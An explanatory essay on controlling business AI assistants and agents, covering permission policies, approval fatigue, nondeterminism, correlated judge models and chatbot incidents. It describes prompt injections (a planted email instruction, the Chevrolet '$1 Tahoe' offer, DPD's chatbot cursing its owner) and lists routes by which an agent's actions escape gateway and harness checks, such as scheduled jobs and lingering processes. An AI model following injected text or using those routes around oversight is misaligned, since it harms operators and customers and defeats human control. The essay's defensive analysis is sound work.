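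A shop can write its refund rules once, but an office assistant needs different permissions for each task. Progent has a language model write these permissions from the user's request and revise them as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes permission to read messages and post there. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent has no permission to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

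The planted instruction might also fool the model that revises the policy. Progent therefore passes every revision to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If P is the old policy, P′ the new one, and A the set of tool calls that a policy allows, a revision takes effect automatically only if

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

A revision needs approval if the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. If a revision lowered a refund limit from $100 to $60, the solver would find no such call. If it raised the limit to $600, the solver would find one, such as a refund of $101. In tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated assistants, 6% of revisions needed approval.

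| Arrangement on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Progent, with the first policy left unchanged | 2.5% |
| Progent, with every wider permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Progent, with a person reviewing the first policy and every wider permission | 0% |

The low rate of 1.0%, the paper's headline result, reflects how well GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote the policies, chose the permissions. The solver could not block anything in that configuration, because the software approved whatever the solver flagged. The solver's guarantee only matters when a person or a stricter setting can refuse what it flags.

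On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. No attacks succeeded when the rules were written by hand. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

*Progent* assumes that the user is honest, which the shop cannot assume about its customers. If a model writes the policy from a dishonest customer's request, the policy might permit the refund she wants. But Progent also accepts fixed rules from the company that task-specific permissions cannot override, and the shop's four lines would belong there. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on the grounds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, even with Progent's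 checking tools. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the agent's permissions, such as a planted text that makes a shopping agent prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices.

Microsoft released a broader set of tools, the Agent Governance Toolkit, in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit's policy engine intercepts each action before it runs and takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Developers can write the rules in several existing policy languages and connect the toolkit to common software for building agents. *Securing MCP* gives no violation rate with the toolkit switched on, so its result for written instructions can't be compared with one for the toolkit.

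Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is unusually frank about the toolkit's weaknesses. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load a policy, it allows every action, yet the dashboard still labels the agent "governed". (Progent would block everything in that case, as would the toolkit's strict mode.) The toolkit's log records whether it allowed an action, not whether the action worked. If the shop counted a refund that the check had allowed but the bank had rejected toward its one-refund limit, the customer would be unable to get her money. The 0.1-millisecond delay applies only to a single agent, and checking messages between agents on different machines can take 5 to 50 milliseconds.

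A bigger problem is that the toolkit judges each action separately. In Microsoft's example, an agent is allowed to read a database and post on Slack. It can read the customer list and post it in a public channel, because the policy allows each step. Microsoft plans to add rules for sequences of actions, but for now it suggests limiting the number of tool calls.

*AgentTrust* checks sequences of actions by comparing each session's history with seven known attack patterns, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to another computer. It also rewrites disguised commands in their plain form before applying its rules, because an attacker can, for example, evade a search for the deletion command by giving it another name. The system can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. It reached the right verdict in 95.0% of its developer's 300 test scenarios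 but rated the level of risk correctly in only 73.7%. On 630 further scenarios, 96.7% of its verdicts were correct, but the developer had patched the rules beforehand and does not present these scenarios as new to the system. The seven patterns leave out most of what can go wrong in a particular business. The shop, for example, would have to write its own pattern to catch a customer who claims $90 on each of ten orders.

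### When a person has to approve

The shop's policy sends refunds over $100 to a manager, which helps only if the manager examines them. The best evidence on whether people examine what they're asked to approve comes from programming agents. Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

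*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding study for which a research company hired 1,053 testers. In each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic command classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). People stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

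The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, where losing a file would not have harmed them, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so people may well pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

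*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar decline among people reviewing code written by AI agents. Over time, the reviewers approved more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments. Those whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits habit better than a correct judgment that the agents were reliable.

Approval prompts are partly why user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command can look routine but run a script that does almost anything.

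The shop can improve the screen its manager uses to approve requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible, and that irreversible actions require stronger warnings or a second confirmation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the new request alongside related earlier actions and their combined consequences. With both changes, a manager reviewing a $240 refund would see the price of the order, the customer's other refunds that month, and whether the shop could recover the payment.

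The approval threshold also determines how much attention each request gets. Suppose the shop makes 300 refunds a day, 15 of them over $100. A manager can examine those 15 properly. If the shop lowered the threshold to $10 to be safer, nearly all 300 would need approval, and the manager would probably start approving them without checking them.

A company can measure whether approvals have become a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if they have, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy allows. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. It also recommends inserting requests that look harmless but contain a serious error, and blocking them before they take effect. For example, the shop could ask its manager to approve a $240 refund for a $24 lamp and check whether the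 manager notices the error.

An automatic classifier can take over much of the reviewing, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked it with synthetic examples, it missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use. A written rule, such as a $100 limit, avoids this kind of error because software compares $240 with $100 exactly.

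### Actions that go around the check

A check can only stop actions that reach it, and an agent that can run code has many ways around it. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes and compared eight arrangements by how many of those routes each would check.

Many agents get their tools from tool servers, separate programs that offer functions such as database search. A gateway is a control that checks what passes between the agent and these servers. Other controls run inside the harness, the program that sends prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls. Controls can also run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files or network connections.

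| Where the control is | Routes checked, of 15 | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway | 1 | The tool request |
| Gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1, and 1 blocked | The tool request |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 blocked | The tool request |
| Permission checks in the harness | 5 | Tool name, values and session |
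| Permission checks in the harness, plus a gateway | 5 | All of this and the tool request |
| Policy engine in the harness | 5 | The values |
| Kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and process history |

The figures exclude routes that a control would check only in some configurations. For example, when an agent delegates work to another agent, that work is checked only if the second agent uses the same controls. A gateway can inspect only the tool-server calls that pass through it. Most of the existing controls that Toyoda and colleagues classified are gateways or run inside the harness, and Microsoft's toolkit is a gateway.

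Five routes escape every arrangement outside the kernel:

- The harness opens a file or network connection directly.
- The agent contacts another program on the same computer, which acts for it or passes the request on.
- The agent leaves a job with a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A process that the agent started keeps working after the approved tool call has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back to the harness.

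If the shop's agent could write scripts, it might schedule one to issue refunds at midnight. Those refunds would go out unchecked, because the check would have approved, at most, the creation of the script file.

Toyoda and colleagues tested the analysis by having each arrangement carry out the same 15 actions. They replayed fixed tool calls instead of using a live model, so the actions never varied between runs. Before each run, the software attempted one forbidden action to confirm that the control was working. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and the researchers treated its record as the truth when checking the control's own log. An action counted as checked if the control had made a decision about it, as bypassed if it took effect without a decision, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network block, had stopped it.

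On its own, the gateway checked only tool calls sent over the network. Adding permission checks in the harness meant that all seven tool calls were checked, but none of the other eight actions were.

ActPlane, the kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, did much worse than a control in the kernel could. It can observe only the operations that its developers have connected it to. It checked seven of the 15 actions, stopping one of them, and missed all seven tool calls and one network message. ActPlane and the harness checks would together have checked 14 of the 15, though nobody ran the combination.

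The experiments tested only four of the 15 routes: tool calls over the network, calls to local tool servers, direct operations by the harness and direct network connections. The table's entries for the other 11 are based on analysis. Of the five routes that bypass every check outside the kernel, the experiments tested only direct operations. Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list in discussion with two AI models, and there may be other routes.

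A company can avoid part of this problem by putting the check in the service that carries out the action. If only the refund service holds the password for the payment provider, and that service applies the four-line policy itself, then a script run at midnight has to pass the same test as an ordinary tool call. This works for payments because they all go through the payment provider. It is harder for confidential data, which can leave through any file, message or network connection.

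### Commitments made in words

An assistant can also commit a company to something without calling a tool. In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, had a chatbot on its website that answered customers' questions. According to VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1?*, software developer Chris Bakke told the chatbot to end every response by saying it was "a legally binding offer", however ridiculous the question. Bakke then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which normally started at $58,195, and the chatbot accepted.

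The chatbot was a language model product, and the attack was a direct prompt injection. The software company Fullpath had built the chatbot on ChatGPT for car dealers. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* reports that Fullpath had adapted it to car sales and linked it to dealers' systems so that it could give specific information.

In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Fullpath's chief executive, Horwitz (2023), wrote that people made 3,000 attempts to get silly statements out of the chatbot and that 99% failed. About 30 would therefore have succeeded, and one success was enough to make the chatbot notorious. Horwitz added that Fullpath had since taken measures against such attempts, but did not describe them. Several dealers disabled their chatbots.

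The product accepted the offer in the text of a reply, without calling a tool, so a rule that checked tool calls for car sales would have had nothing to inspect. A filter for insults or threats would not have flagged the reply either, because it was a friendly answer about a price.

The second well-known case probably did not involve a language model, though it is often told as a story about AI. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

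Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

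The tribunal did not establish what kind of program the chatbot was, because Air Canada gave it no information about that. Moffatt used the chatbot shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available. Ars Technica noted that in March 2023 Air Canada's chief information officer had described the chatbot's launch as an AI "experiment". Both statements can be true, because companies also used the term AI for older chatbots that matched a customer's question to a reply written in advance. So the wrong answer about bereavement fares may have been a sentence that a person wrote and nobody corrected.

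If the Air Canada chatbot's reply was scripted, somebody could have found the error by comparing the script with the fares page once, before any customer saw it. A language model writes a new reply each time, so each reply has to be checked while the product is running. The tribunal's reasoning covers both kinds of chatbot, although a small-claims decision has limited weight as a precedent.

Neither of the policy engines described above covers such replies. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text, and Microsoft refers its users to a content filter. The shop can reduce the problem by having software insert prices and return periods from its records, so the model doesn't have to write them. It would still need a filter on the finished reply, because the model could promise the customer something else in its own words.

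## What can be controlled when the same input can give different outputs?

Language models are non-deterministic for several reasons, and a company that rents its model controls few of them.

### Random sampling

Software normally draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model has computed. Suppose the shop's assistant has written "You can return the lamp within", and the model gives "30" a probability of 90% and "90" 10%. If the correct period is 30 days, about one customer in ten will read the wrong one.

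The temperature setting changes these odds. If p is a token's original probability and T is the temperature, then

```
new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)
```

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "90" falls to 1.2%, so about one customer in 82 reads it. At zero, the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, so every customer reads "30".

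The shop may not be able to change the temperature setting. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not support custom temperatures. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

### Rounding errors and busy servers

Answers can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

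Thinking Machines Lab found that the same input can give different outputs mainly because the number of requests a server handles together varies. A server groups requests from several customers into a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The shop's request may thus produce slightly different numbers at noon, when the server is busy, than at midnight. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on an AI chip, they got exactly the same result every time.

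These rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the software picks. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

To measure the effect, the researchers sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but the same variation could lead a model to give one customer the right return period and another the wrong one.

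The researchers then rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. However, the fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

Later work has reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for the improved version above. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that a single customer who needs repeatable output can push a whole batch onto the slower routines, cutting its throughput by 56%. The system it proposes verifies only the requests that need repeatability. This works well when few requests need it, but according to *CoRun* (2026), the system is slower than the original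 fix when every request does.

*Vosti* (2026) notes that even with the arithmetic fixed, the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results must supply the same input each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can also change answers, especially in models that reason at length, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

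A shop that rents its model can do none of this itself. In November 2023 OpenAI gave developers a partial remedy, a number called a seed that fixes the random draws. Each response also carried a "fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI changes its servers or the model. In OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), five requests with the same seed, a temperature of zero and the same fingerprint still produced four different texts, though these were much more alike than texts produced without the seed. In *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, OpenAI still offers only "(mostly) deterministic" output, and Microsoft warns its customers that some variation remains common.

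### Changes by the provider

The provider can also change the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version of GPT-4 usually gave and the June version left out, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The June version called nearly every number composite, and since half the numbers were prime, that alone would score about 50%. This does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, but the change would have caused much the same problem for a company whose product relied on the old behaviour.

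Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that developers could choose by name at the time. The shop can avoid many surprises by naming a dated version instead of an alias such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", which OpenAI pointed to a new model in October 2026 and again in November. But a model can still change under a fixed name. In September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how two of its GPT-6 models read images, and advised customers who used images to rerun their tests.

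### Repeatable and wrong

If the model gives "90" the higher probability, setting the temperature to zero makes the assistant give every customer the wrong answer instead of only some. Repeatability does not make an answer correct, but it lets a tester find the mistake by asking the question once and lets a programmer confirm the fix.

Repeatable output also applies only to identical inputs. A customer who writes "How long have I got to send this back?" has made a new request, even if the last customer asked the same thing in different words. A different order number in the prompt also makes it a new request. Almost no two prompts to a support assistant match exactly, so the shop would rarely benefit from repeatable output while serving customers. It would benefit mainly when investigating a complaint, by sending the stored prompt again. *LLM-42* observes that developers use repeatable output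 mostly for debugging and verification.

### Failures too rare to find in testing

Testing each prompt once can give a misleading result. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with different seeds and temperatures. Another model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. At temperature zero it still changed for 5% to 12%, although some of those changes were errors by the judging model. Requests for copyrighted text produced the least stable results, probably because it is less clear whether the model should refuse them. Larger commercial models may be more consistent.

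More runs help, but they find rare failures slowly. Suppose the shop's assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of promising a refund it shouldn't. The chance of seeing no such promise in 1,000 test runs is

```
(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905
```

The failure would go undetected about 90% of the time, but it would occur about 100 times in a million requests. At 10,000 messages a day, the shop would make one such promise a day on average.

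The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3/n.

| Test runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
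| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 runs without a failure, which is as many messages as it receives in three days. A person or another model would also have to judge all 30,000 replies, and each failure the judge missed would make the calculated bound too low.

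The bound holds only if the test runs resemble real traffic. Thirty thousand runs of one question are weak evidence about other questions, and an attacker will look for the inputs that fail. A new model version also makes the old results unreliable.

### Controls that do not need a predictable model

A check on each reply can stop mistakes that testing missed. If it caught 90% of the assistant's mistaken promises, about ten in a million would reach customers instead of 100, though it would also raise some false alarms.

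The shop can also restrict the form of an answer. Before drawing each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero. If the reason for a return must be "damaged", "late" or "unwanted", the model cannot put anything else in that field, at any temperature. In October 2026 OpenAI released the Decisions API for this kind of use. It turns text and images into typed answers, which are values of a set kind instead of free prose. A correctly formatted answer can still be false. The model can choose "damaged" for a lamp that arrived intact, and a program may accept that one-word answer more readily than a person would accept a rambling explanation.

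For sensitive subjects, the shop can use fixed replies. If a customer writes that a lamp has caught fire, the model only has to recognise the subject, and the software sends safety instructions that someone at the shop has written and checked. The model may still miss the subject, and a fixed reply sometimes won't fit the question, but when the model does recognise the subject, the shop knows every sentence the customer could receive.

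Finally, the shop needs a way to undo a change. It can store each version of its prompt, filter settings and model name, and go back to the last version that worked. This stops working once the provider withdraws the old model. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down four models for transcribing speech. If the shop still has staff to take over, a switch that turns the assistant off and sends customers to them works in every case.

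### Checkers that also vary

Many of these checks themselves rely on language models. In *Securing AI*, an essay from the venture capital firm Greylock, the investor Jason Risch objected that such controls add "another non-deterministic circular dependency".

A checker that catches a random 90% of bad replies stops as many on average as one that always catches the same 90%. An attacker who finds a phrase that the consistent checker misses can keep using it, while one facing the varying checker can retry a blocked phrase and may get it through. The hallucination check in NeMo Guardrails relies on variation between the model's replies. Where the shop can write a rule in code, such as a refund limit, it avoids the problem altogether.

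Shared mistakes are more serious. If the assistant promises 90 days because the returns page is badly worded, a second call to the same model with the same page will probably make the same mistake and approve the reply.

Voting among several checkers reduces misses only if the checkers miss different replies. If three checkers each miss 10% of bad replies, a majority vote misses 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when all three miss the same replies. Blocking a reply whenever any one checker flags it would cut the misses to 0.1% with independent errors, but if each checker wrongly flagged 1% of good replies, almost 3% of good replies would be blocked.

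In practice, the errors overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. To measure how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used

```
effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)
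```

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second collection of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. People often disagree about such items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found that errors overlapped to a similar degree when the judges had to choose the better of two answers.

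A panel can do better when its members have different roles. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) used a panel of different models to review proposed changes to computer systems, such as deleting old backups. The models had different roles, including security auditor and database administrator. Some roles could veto a change, and the system gave more weight to reviewers with better records.

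| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules alone | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed the change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Giving every reviewer the same general role raised unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 14.8%, so having different roles seems to have helped a great deal. Kohli's judges, in contrast, all had the same instructions. When He and Yu simulated reviewers with fully correlated errors, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

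These results probably make the mixed panel look better than it is. He and Yu generated the 500 scenarios from templates and labelled them themselves, and the single-model panel used only a small, fast model. The median review time ranged from 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk. The shop could accept that delay before a large refund, but hardly before every reply.

### Tessa and DPD

Two well-known chatbot failures happened without a sophisticated attacker. The first involved Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa in May 2023 how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than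 2,000 calories a day.

NEDA first told Cheddar News that somebody had "hacked" the chatbot, and that its arrangement with Cass, the company that ran Tessa, did not allow generated text. It later said that Cass had changed Tessa without its approval. Cass's chief executive told Michigan Public that a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. In these later accounts, both organisations attributed the problem to the upgrade, and neither mentioned a hacker.

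The researchers who built Tessa had given it only prewritten replies, because they thought AI was not ready for these users. Keeping to that design would have prevented the diet advice. An ordinary filter for harmful content would probably have missed it, since most people would find the advice harmless. A filter with a written policy against calorie limits and weight-loss targets could have caught it.

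Testing might have been enough. Gizmodo reported that a psychologist, Alexis Conason, got similar weight-loss advice from Tessa, so the failure does not seem to have been rare. A few trial conversations after the upgrade would probably have exposed it. Gizmodo also noted that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's roughly 2,500 users had received such advice. Complete logs would show the number.

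Fixed replies need checking too. In October 2022, another specialist complained that Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass's chief executive said this text was scripted, but a leader of the original research team denied that her team had written it.

NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. It had already announced the closure of its telephone helpline and had promoted Tessa to people who needed help.

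In the second case, in January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, got its support chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. When asked to recommend better delivery firms, the chatbot called DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world" (HCAMag, *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*). Beauchamp needed no technical trick; Fortune (2024) quotes the chatbot agreeing to swear if that would be helpful.

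DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before. In a statement quoted by Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*, the company also said it had used AI in its chat "successfully for a number of years". It did not explain what the update had changed. The update may have caused the behaviour, or the chatbot may already have been able to swear but nobody had asked it to.

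Checking each reply against a list of forbidden words would have caught the swearing. The poem and the remark about the "worst delivery firm" contained no forbidden words, so stopping them would have required a filter that limits the chatbot to permitted requests, such as tracking a parcel. DPD could also have tested the chatbot with a few rude or off-topic requests after the update. It was able to disable the AI part of the chat immediately. IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears* notes that the company also had human customer service, so customers could still reach a person.

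## Why were these controls immature in 2023, and which of the reasons remain?

A few test conversations and a simple filter would probably have prevented the failures at NEDA and DPD, so missing technology cannot be the only reason companies had so little control over their products. Developers also had little time and no agreed list of what could go wrong. Many security chiefs worried more about their own staff than about their products. Model suppliers gave customers few ways to inspect or adjust the safeguards, and some problems had no known solution.

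### Little time to build

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and opened the model behind it to developers on 1 March 2023. It added structured tool calls on 13 June. Until then, a developer who wanted an OpenAI model to issue a refund had to ask it to write a command as ordinary text, and also had to write code to find the command in the reply.

| Date in 2023 | Release | Days after developers got ChatGPT's model |
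|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Guardrails AI (public by this date) | 14 |
| 25 April | NeMo Guardrails | 55 |
| 4 May | Arthur Shield, beta | 64 |
| 14 May | Rebuff | 74 |
| 13 June | OpenAI's structured tool calls | 104 |
| 12 October | Lakera Guard, full launch | 225 |
| 28 November | AWS's guardrails, preview | 272 |

The first four control products came out before OpenAI had a standard form for tool calls, which helps to explain why they checked text and not actions. Without one, a supplier of software for checking refunds would have had to adapt its product to each customer's way of writing commands.

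Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the state of text filters. OpenAI had given selected developers access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released its moderation endpoint three months before ChatGPT, and Goodside had demonstrated prompt injection in September 2022. ChatGPT increased the number of companies that wanted to build language model products, and security suppliers often follow their customers after a delay. Greylock noted that many of the largest and fastest-growing cloud security companies had started years after businesses began moving to the cloud.

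OpenAI introduced structured tool calls in June 2023, and Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit 34 months later, in April 2026. As of December 2026, a company whose assistant has a dozen fixed functions can no longer blame immature controls on a lack of time. Developers of agents that operate whole computers have a stronger case for that explanation, because both the agents and the models behind them are still changing quickly.

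### No common list of risks

In the spring of 2023 Steve Wilson, a software executive, spent a weekend drafting a list of the main security risks in language model applications. He did so because no comprehensive resource existed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson describes a few research papers and blog posts but "very little organized research". He used ChatGPT to summarise these papers and posts, then to write a draft in the format of an older list of risks for websites.

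The older list came from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP adopted Wilson's project in May. Trend Micro, a security company, counted two drafts by July, and Paganini (2023) reported the release of version 1.0 on 3 August in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*. The list was still unsettled, and *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (OWASP, 2023) describes a revision about two months later that dealt with 35 suggestions and clarified the differences between similar risks.

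OWASP (2023) wrote that companies were adopting language models faster than they could establish security practices, and that developers had only "scattered resources". OWASP had an interest in stressing the need for its list, but the products of the time support its claim. For example, OpenAI's endpoint and Arthur Shield covered largely different risks, and a buyer in June 2023 had no shared list to compare them against.

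OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, a directory of products, labels many entries with codes from the organization's 2023 list of risks, so a buyer can find products meant for prompt injection or data leaks. The labels do not show how well a product works, and OWASP states that the directory is not an endorsement.

Later editions rest on more evidence. OWASP published a second edition in November 2024, and Wilson said at the time that "we've learned so much more" since the first, according to OWASP. OWASP (2025) developed a separate list for agents with more than 100 experts and published it on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real security incidents for the edition of 3 August 2026.

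The experts' rankings did not always match the incident records. Prompt injection ranked first in 2026, as it had in 2023, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports few recorded incidents of it. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that defences stop many attacks before they become incidents. The low count could also mean that few attackers try, or that companies miss the attacks that succeed. The top position therefore depends largely on expert judgement.

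A common list has existed since August 2023, or since late 2024 if the first edition was too rough to use. Agreeing on policies is harder because much of a policy is specific to one business. The lists also set no pass mark, such as the share of attacks a filter must stop. OWASP (2026) has since taken over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification meant to extend OWASP's guidance to enforcement while an agent is running.

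### Buyers who worried about their staff

In the spring of 2023, Korean media reported that engineers at Samsung's chip business had put confidential material into ChatGPT within weeks of getting permission to use it. One had pasted in source code to find a fault, and another had submitted a meeting transcript to get a summary. In early May, Samsung banned such tools on company devices.

Samsung's secrets went to a product it had not built, so it needed a control on what left its own network. A filter on a customer-facing assistant would not have helped. Cloudflare announced a suite for controlling outgoing data two weeks after the ban.

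Other large companies had similar concerns. In 2023, Jason Risch of Greylock spoke to security and technology chiefs at some of America's 100 largest companies and at established start-ups. Their immediate priority was to find out which AI tools employees were using and who had access, and to log prompts and responses. Risch warned that employees might enter personal data that could later appear in a model's answers. He listed prompt injection and false or toxic replies under "potential" uses for security products, and said attacks on models "so far seem more theoretical".

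Greylock is an investor, and the essay invited founders of AI security companies to get in touch. Greylock therefore had a reason to exaggerate demand for such companies, but less reason to call attacks theoretical, since start-ups that sell protection would benefit from the claim that attacks were real. Risch did not give the number of executives or any figures for their answers, so the essay is good evidence of what some large buyers wanted first, but only weak evidence about buyers in general.

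In January 2024, Gartner's *Generative AI Adoption* (Xu and Schmidt, 2024) listed both data loss and prompt injection as especially common risks that security staff should deal with first. It distinguished companies that use finished AI services from those that build their own applications, and described security for generative AI as "nascent", with early-stage start-ups trying to meet the need.

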